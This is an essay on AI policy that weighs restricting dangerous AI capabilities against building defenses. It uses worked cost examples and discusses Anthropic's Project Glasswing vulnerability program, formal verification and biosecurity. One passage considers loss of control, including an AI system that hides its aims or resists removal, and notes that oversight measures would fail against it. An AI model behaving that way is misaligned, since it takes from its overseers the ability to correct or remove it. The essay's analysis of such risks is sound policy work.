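All these writers except Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would accept, or at least don't rule out, some temporary restriction of AI models or chips. Much of their disagreement is about how long it should last and what sacrifices it would justify.

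### The probability at which the choice flips

Suppose a government is worried about one dangerous capability and measures every expense, loss and harm in the same units. Restrictions cause a loss of 20, counting lost business and freedom. If they work, nobody misuses the capability. If they fail and no defenses are ready, the harm is 100. Building defenses costs 10 and reduces the harm to 40.

If restriction works with probability *p*, its expected cost is 20 + 100(1 − *p*). Defense alone costs 10 + 40, or 50. Restriction is therefore better if

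20 + 100(1 − *p*) < 50, or *p* > 0.7

A government that puts the chance that restriction will work at 60% should still choose defense, because wrongly relying on restriction does more damage than wrongly relying on defense. Relying on restriction when it fails raises the loss from 50 to 120, while relying on defense when restriction would have worked raises it from 20 to 50.

The government can also do both. That costs 30, plus 40 if restriction fails.

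| Chance that restriction works | Restriction alone | Defense alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90 | 50 | 58 |
| 50% | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| 70% | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| 90% | 30 | 50 | 34 |

Restricting AI and also defending against it is the best choice when the chance that restriction works is between 50% and about 83%. In that range, restriction is likely enough to work to be worth trying, but likely enough to fail that defenses are worth having too. An optimist who puts the chance at 75% and a moderate pessimist who puts it at 55% should therefore support the same policy, although they disagree about whether AI is governable.

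The numbers are invented, and changing them can change the result. If an unprotected failure would do 300 units of harm, restriction alone beats defense alone only when restriction is more than 90% likely to work. If restriction itself does 40 units of harm instead of 20, doing both is never the least harmful choice, however likely restriction is to work. The choice can therefore depend as much on lost civil liberties or business as on whether inspectors can find hidden chips.

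### What a month of delay is worth

Most restrictions on AI would only delay the spread of a capability. Suppose defenders need 12 months to prepare and the capability will spread in six, which leaves six months of exposure. Suppose also that misuse does 10 units of harm a month during that period and 1 unit a month once defenses are ready, and that restriction itself does 3 units of harm a month.

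| Extra delay | Harm avoided | Cost of the delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 6 months | 60 | 18 | 42 |
| 12 months | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| 24 months | 78 | 72 | 6 |

Delay gains 7 units in each of the first six months and loses 2 in each later month. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation can delay AI's spread by at most a few months, but in this example those early months are the ones in which delay helps.

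Governments rarely know how long preparation will take. If there were an even chance that defenders needed 18 months instead of 12, each month of restriction from the seventh to the twelfth would avoid 5.5 units of harm on average, still more than it costs. Some margin is sensible, but a restriction without an end date is hard to justify on these figures.

The table also applies only if defenders start work immediately. If they wait until the capability has spread, they will face 12 months of exposure however long the delay was.

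### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic tried this strategy in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to organizations that could use it to secure important software. The company judged that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have equally capable models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the program, the company also committed up to $100 million in free use. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Fortune (2026) reports that roughly 40 more organizations got access.

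The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. On May 22, Anthropic reported that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as serious, which suggests that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are. Anthropic had told the projects about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the projects had fixed 75 of those, or about 2% of the likely total.

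The count for flaws of all severities was similar. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) quotes the company's figures of 1,596 flaws disclosed in 281 projects and 97 fixed.

These figures come from only six weeks after the launch, and developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public, so the share must have risen since. But volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Organizations that fix their own code did better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model.

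A fix also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did to attack Firefox. Faster patching by developers could therefore leave users who are slow to update more exposed.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and health care. It expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). GLM-5.3 came out about three months later. The first partners thus had a head start of roughly five months, and the hospitals and water companies had about three. Anthropic had warned at the launch that the defensive work might take years. The delay was useful because organizations used it, though nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented. It probably ended while each further month would still have been valuable.

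### Proofs instead of patches

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets an exact description of what it should do. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, whereas a patch removes one. Formal verification used to take experts years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse.

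EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains how this worked. Developers already check the libraries by fuzz testing, which runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see if it crashes, but can't cover every input. The researchers restated what 239 of these tests check as mathematical claims, and Claude wrote the proofs. A small proof-checking program called the Rocq kernel then verified them, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The proofs show that the tested programs won't crash or make a memory error on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks.

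The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, which few phones or servers use, and it relies on a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the hard part. For example, a login program proven never to crash could still accept the wrong password. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but doesn't feel confident in a system just because someone has verified it.

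Even so, proofs have a major advantage over patches if AI keeps spreading. Developers who rely on patches have to search their code again whenever a better model appears. A proof still holds against a more capable attacker, provided the code stays the same and the real machine behaves like the modeled one. Proofs also don't require an agreement with China or control over open-weight models.

### Germs and uncontrolled AI systems

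Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks because human bodies can't be updated like software. Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she also wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. An attacker who has a model's instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can make each harder to acquire.

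Several of these measures are also restrictions, but on biology instead of AI. They apply the optimistic reading's logic to a different input, since somebody still has to make the pathogen even though instructions are easy to copy. Such restrictions are probably the most promising way to limit the damage from a model that has already spread. They may still be inadequate, because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people.

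Losing control of an AI system is a different problem. Bernardi and colleagues consider the risk that institutions gradually hand important decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them. They suggest limits on automation, human approval for major decisions, protection for whistleblowers and powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. These are reasonable responses to gradual overreliance, but they would help much less against a system that hid its aims or resisted removal. Toner excludes this risk from her argument because nobody has experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

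Narayanan and Kapoor's plan has a similar gap. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one of the plan's four groups of measures assumes that humans remain in control of AI. The other three are meant to protect democratic institutions, build the capacity for defense, and help regardless of how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that drastic steps to prevent a loss of control would do serious damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

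The case for restriction is much stronger when defenses are weak. If defense reduces the harm only from 100 to 90 and the other numbers stay the same, the total loss from defense alone is 100. Restriction is then better if it has more than a 20% chance of working. So restriction could be the better choice here despite the same doubts about governability that favor defense against hackers.

Restriction is also more practical against this danger, at least at first. A system too capable to control would probably appear first at one of the few developers with enormous computing clusters, the frontier developers Toner would target. She thinks chip controls could reduce how many organizations can build such clusters, though they can't stop someone from running a small model in a basement. But rules that apply only when a company releases a model would miss much of the risk, since Lawfare notes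 that some of the most serious future dangers may come from models that companies use internally. A capability that is dangerous at the frontier will also eventually become cheap, so restriction again provides only time, in this case for research on keeping AI under control.

### Who pays for each policy

The most obvious drawback of restriction is that it blocks legitimate users along with dangerous ones. A model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the power governments would need to keep restrictions in place. As models became cheaper, governments would have to license more developers, restrict open-weight models and perhaps limit where researchers could move. They challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

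Restrictions don't always grow. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A law can also include limits from the start, such as an expiry date and a right of appeal.

Restriction concentrates power even when no government is involved. Anthropic chose which organizations could use its tool to look for flaws in the world's software before anyone else had a comparable one, and its first partners included some of the largest companies in the world. When officials choose who gets access, favoritism is a risk. Lawfare suggests that approval under the secretive American process of 2026 may have depended as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

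The costs of defending against AI are less visible than those of restricting it. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but others have to pay for it. Much of the work falls on hospitals, schools, local governments and volunteer programmers, who earn nothing from selling AI. Charging developers of the most capable models a fee could shift some of this burden to them.

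Defense also depends on many organizations acting at once. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at coordinating such work, and think this helps explain the appeal of restriction, which a president can often impose alone. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Anyone who doubts that governments can restrict AI should therefore be cautious about assuming they can prepare for it.

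Defense also involves surveillance. Screening DNA orders means recording who buys what, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest having social media users prove they are human before opening an account. Such checks are narrower than monitoring everyone's computers, but they still reduce privacy.

### When restriction gets in the way of defense

Restricting AI conflicts with defending against it when defenders need the model that a government or company is withholding. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced hacking abilities to protect themselves. The model could leak from or be misused by any of them that get access, but those without it have to prepare with weaker tools.

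This can cancel the benefit of delay. If a restriction postpones the spread of a capability by six months but defenders then need 18 months instead of 12, society is exposed for as long as before. In the earlier decision example, restricting and defending together is never the best choice if restriction weakens defenses so much that the remaining harm rises from 40 to more than about 67. The government's June 12 order had this flaw, because it led Anthropic to cut off everyone's access to Mythos 5, including that of the organizations using it for defense.

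Restricting AI can also make people less willing to prepare for attacks. A hospital that expects the government to stop criminals from getting AI models that can hack has less reason to replace its old computers, and it will be in more danger if the controls fail.

Giving different users different levels of access reduces the conflict. The encryption controls of the 1990s similarly made exceptions for banks. In October, Anthropic replaced its limited program with three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use models with fewer safeguards.

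Limiting a model to approved applicants becomes less useful once open-weight models catch up. Attackers can then use a model with similar abilities and no checks, while a defender whose application fails has to use a worse one. A restriction meant to gain time should therefore loosen as similar models spread, starting with the defenders who have waited longest for access.
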